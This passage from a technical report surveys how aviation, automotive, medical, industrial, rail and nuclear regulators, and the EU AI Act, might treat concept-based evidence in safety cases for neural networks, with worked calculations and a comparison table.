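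According to mefby's unofficial summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft treats the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. A developer who cannot trace an output to a rule would instead show that the system produced it under conditions declared in advance. If the final version keeps this idea, a reliable concept predicate for "wet runway" may be more useful to an applicant than an explanation of how the network recognises a runway.

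The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has taken a different route. It works out the necessary evidence with individual applicants and plans to write general rules later. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe six properties that the FAA expects applicants to cover in their requirements and evidence:

- how closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs
- how the model behaves inside and outside its operational design domain
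- the expected error in use
- statistical confidence in the outputs
- sensitivity to changes in the input
- whether the data cover all valid inputs

Concept predicates could help with the second and last of these by describing the conditions in which the model works and the gaps in its data. The other four are mostly numerical measurements of the model's outputs, and a developer needs correct answers to compare those outputs with.

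The two agencies also help write a joint standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It adds a development process for machine learning to the existing processes for aircraft systems, software and hardware. The first edition covers only levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. Slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the two bodies responsible, gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027.

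The FAA is concerned that the draft emphasises the development process over the finished model. Concept methods examine the trained network itself, as the FAA would prefer, but usually on the developer's computers. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that converting a model for an aircraft's limited hardware can change its behaviour slightly, so a developer should repeat the concept tests on the converted version.

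### Road vehicles: hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. It rates each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. A shuttle bus that fails to brake for pedestrians on a busy campus would probably get the highest rating, ASIL D. The standard's target for random hardware failures at that level is fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour.

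A network can miss a faded stop sign without malfunctioning in this sense, because the camera, the chip and the code can all work as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Developers who follow it look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a limitation of the design into a hazard, and reduce the risk from both known and unknown ones.

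Concept rules are useful for finding triggering conditions. For example, the body-part rule of Schwalbe and colleagues exposed errors with slightly hidden faces and with people behind obstacles. A team can add such conditions to its hazard list and test them. The method doesn't reveal people whom the network fails to represent at all, so it can't support a claim that few unknown conditions remain. ISO 21448 also calls for evidence about that residual risk. Manufacturers usually provide it by driving or simulating many kilometres and comparing the results with a target they have justified.

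ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, connects the two standards to AI. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the data used to build them, and the assurance argument that ties the evidence together. Concept predicates could make some of its requirements measurable. For example, a team might replace "the training data represent the operating conditions" with minimum numbers of images for rain, darkness and road works. The team would still need to justify its choice of conditions and numbers.

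UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is the most open to new kinds of evidence because it is built around the safety case. It lists topics the case must address and lets developers choose the methods. It also calls for developers to track indicators that show whether the case still holds once vehicles are in use. One such indicator could be the number of "arm without a person" alarms per 1,000 kilometres. A rise would suggest that the detector is missing more people. A fall could mean that the detector has improved or that a software update has disabled the arm classifier, so the team should track the classifier's accuracy too.

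### Covering the operational design domain

Autonomous vehicle developers describe the operational design domain with attributes such as weather, light, road type and speed. Even a modest description has too many combinations to test. With ten attributes of four values each, there are

4^10 = 1,048,576

combinations, so a million images could not cover each of them once. A common compromise is to cover every pair of values, such as "night" with "snow". There are 45 pairs of attributes with 16 combinations each, which makes only 720. Zheng and colleagues recommend counting coverage in terms of objects, relations and events rather than neurons, and testing most heavily near the limits stated in a component's contract.

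Concept predicates can do this counting on unlabelled images, as SemaLens proposes, but the totals are misleading for rare conditions. Suppose 200 of 10,000 images show rain. A predicate recognises 90% of the rainy images and wrongly reports rain in 5% of the dry ones:

- rainy images counted as rain: 0.90 × 200 = 180
- dry images counted as rain: 0.05 × 9,800 = 490

The report then shows 670 rainy images, more than three times the true number, and 73% of them are dry. The team can correct the total if it has measured both error rates on labelled images:

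(670 − 0.05 × 10,000) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 200

This recovers the number of rainy images but does not identify them. To find out how well the detector works in rain, someone has to look through the 670 candidates. That is far less work than looking through all 10,000, so predicates are useful for finding rare images even when they give inaccurate counts. The corrected total also depends on error rates that may differ between day and night, and a small change in the 5% figure changes the total a lot.

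### Medicine: performance, updates and agreed meanings

Regulators judge diagnostic software mainly by how well it performs on the patients it is meant for. Draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, issued by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in January 2025, recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its data, report performance for relevant groups of patients, explain the device's limits to users and plan how to monitor it in use. Concept scores could show which findings a model handles badly, such as small effusions that it misses more often than large ones, but they could not replace a clinical performance study.

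AI models also change more often than most devices. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 explains how a manufacturer can get planned changes approved in advance. The manufacturer must submit a plan that describes the changes, how they will be developed and tested, and their risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make changes that stay within it without a new application for each one.

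Concept checks would fit well into such a plan. A manufacturer could promise that after each retraining, the score for "fluid" will still detect at least 95% of the effusions in a fixed set of labelled X-rays. The labelled X-rays are essential because retraining can disable a concept classifier, as it did for the "STOP" symbol on traffic signs. If the manufacturer promised only "no more rule violations than before", an update that had broken the check could therefore pass.

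In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires software to be reliable and to perform as intended, and manufacturers must support their claims with a clinical evaluation. An independent body generally needs to review software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The radiology verifier of Singh and colleagues could provide evidence about one property, that diagnoses follow from the stated findings. Reviewers would also want to know what happens to patients when the software removes an unsupported diagnosis, because it removed many correct diagnoses in the CheXpert test.

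Clinical concepts have an advantage as predicates because doctors already have standard vocabularies for them. In chest imaging, the Fleischner Society publishes a glossary, and in the 2008 edition it advised against the common word "infiltrate" because people used it in different ways. A written definition is a better starting point than the caption "a photo of a metallic object", but doctors who share a definition can still disagree about an image.

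A simple invented example shows how this limits the evidence. Two radiologists each report a finding in 10% of X-rays, and they agree on 90% of all the X-rays. If they had chosen at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If the two are equally accurate and make independent errors, each is wrong on about 5% of the X-rays. A perfect predicate would therefore appear to be wrong 5% of the time when scored against one of them, and a manufacturer could not use those labels to demonstrate a lower error rate. A panel of radiologists would help, and so would a more accurate test of the same patients, such as a CT scan.

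Clinicians' concepts are settled enough to serve as predicates when they refer to something physical that another test can confirm, such as fluid around the lung. They are less settled when they express a judgement, such as "suspicious" or "probably benign". Reports also contain phrases like "cannot exclude pneumonia", which a predicate distorts whether it is set to true or false. Singh and colleagues' verifier counts a vague finding as false. A third value, "uncertain", would represent the radiologist's meaning better and avoid giving the solver false certainty.

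### Industrial control, rail and nuclear power

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, and many other standards derive from it. It defines four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a function that operates continuously, SIL 4 corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, much like the targets in aviation. For a function needed no more than once a year, the standard counts failures per demand instead:

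| Level | Failures per demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

Today's concept predicates could meet the numerical requirement for SIL 1. For example, a camera system that monitors a storage tank and misses 5% of leaks would fall within the permitted range. The standard also requires developers to use suitable methods to avoid design errors, and its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

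ISO and IEC took a more flexible approach in TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI published in January 2024. It distinguishes AI technology that existing safety standards can handle, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. Concept predicates could be among the additional methods, since they turn a vague property into one a team can measure. The report offers guidance rather than requirements, and ISO and IEC have started work on a more detailed specification, TS 22440.

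On railways, EU rules set a target of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour for technical failures that could directly cause a catastrophic accident. Rail standards also call for a safety case and an independent assessor, so concept-based evidence would fit in the safety case. As in the aircraft example, an obstacle detector for trains would face a shortage of failure-free hours, but a train usually runs along a known route. A developer could record that route in every season and check the concepts at each location, which is impossible for a car that may drive anywhere.

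Nuclear regulators are the most cautious. For the functions that shut down a reactor, they favour simple, predictable software and backup systems that work on different principles. A network with 512-number embeddings fits these preferences poorly, whatever rules it satisfies. Concept methods are more likely to be useful in inspection, for example by flagging possible cracks in weld images for an engineer, who makes the decision.

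### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act adds duties that apply across industries. It classifies some AI systems as high-risk, including certain safety components of critical infrastructure and of products that already need independent assessment. For aircraft and road vehicles, its requirements take effect through each sector's own rules, so EASA is writing specifications for aviation.

In June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to amendments to the AI Act (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the act, such as critical infrastructure, and the later one to AI in regulated products.

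The act's transparency rules require that organisations using a high-risk system can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and the circumstances in which it may fail. "Stopped because of a pedestrian, confidence 80%" is easier for an operator to interpret than a list of neuron activations, but it is also more misleading if the concept is wrong, as in the example of the swapped red light and pedestrian. A provider that offers such explanations should therefore publish each concept's error rate next to the accuracy of the final decision.

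On robustness, the act requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and protection against attacks such as manipulated inputs. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible solutions, a description that fits runtime monitors and fallback controllers well. Robustness proofs are also relevant, but the act sets no numerical thresholds, so it is unclear whether an assessor would accept a proof that covers only pixel changes smaller than one brightness step. The European standards bodies are supposed to fill in such details, and a provider that follows their harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the requirements those standards cover.

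### Has a regulator accepted concept-based evidence?

There is no well-known case of a regulator accepting concept-based evidence as a main support for a safety claim. Neither EASA's guidance nor the FAA's six properties include concept predicates as a means of compliance. An applicant could still have used them without it being publicly known, because certification files are usually confidential. A company might also have used concept methods to find faults during development without telling the regulator.

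The approval process that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe in most detail shows what the FAA has accepted. Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and process, and test results showing that it met its requirements. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved Issue Paper, the document it uses to handle new certification questions.

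Collins's network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so a formal procedure for calculating the desired answer already existed. The ACAS Xu networks, which verifiers now handle completely, have inputs such as distance and speed that are just as easy to define. Developers of perception systems have no formal procedure for calculating whether an image contains a pedestrian. The Collins case shows that a regulator will accept a neural network, but it doesn't help with the step from pixels to concepts.

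EASA's 2024 concept paper applies parts of its guidance to a camera-based landing system from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing. These examples demonstrate the guidance and do not amount to approval of either system. The taxiing system would be a good place to try concept-based evidence, because the relevant concepts, such as the centre line and the lighting, are physical and easy to check. Păsăreanu and colleagues have also already used rules on a taxiing network's internal values to filter out unreliable images.

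A first applicant would have the best chance with a low-criticality function and a modest claim, such as "These predicates found 14 gaps in our test data, and we filled them." The regulator would have to trust very little, because people can inspect the new images. To accept the claim "The network brakes whenever a pedestrian is present, because a solver proved it," the regulator would have to trust the concept map, the input region and the solver, in a function where an error could kill someone. The table compares the demands in each domain with what concept-based evidence could contribute.

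| Domain | Demand | Possible contribution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Links between requirements and software, test coverage, down to 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour | Links from requirements to tests; monitoring of operating conditions | Unexplained parts of the embedding; concept errors far above the strictest targets; no agreed guidance for levels A and B |
| Road vehicles | Control of malfunctions, triggering conditions and residual risk; coverage of the operational design domain | Discovery of triggering conditions; search for rare test images; indicators for vehicles in use | People and objects the network does not represent; unreliable counts of rare conditions |
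| Medicine | Clinical performance, safe updates, usable information for clinicians | Checks after retraining; diagnosis of weak findings; consistency of reports | Evidence of benefit to patients; disagreement among experts about labels |
| Industrial control | Failure limits by safety integrity level, plus suitable development methods | Rarely needed detection functions at SIL 1 | Evidence for SIL 2 and above |
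| Rail | Safety case, independent assessment, down to 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour | Concept tests along a known route | Too few failure-free hours to demonstrate the target |
| Nuclear power | Simple, predictable software and diverse backups | Support for human inspectors | Unsuitable for reactor shutdown |
| High-risk systems under the EU AI Act | Interpretable output, stated accuracy, robustness to errors and attacks | Readable explanations; runtime monitors | Explanations that may name the wrong concept; no numerical thresholds in the act |
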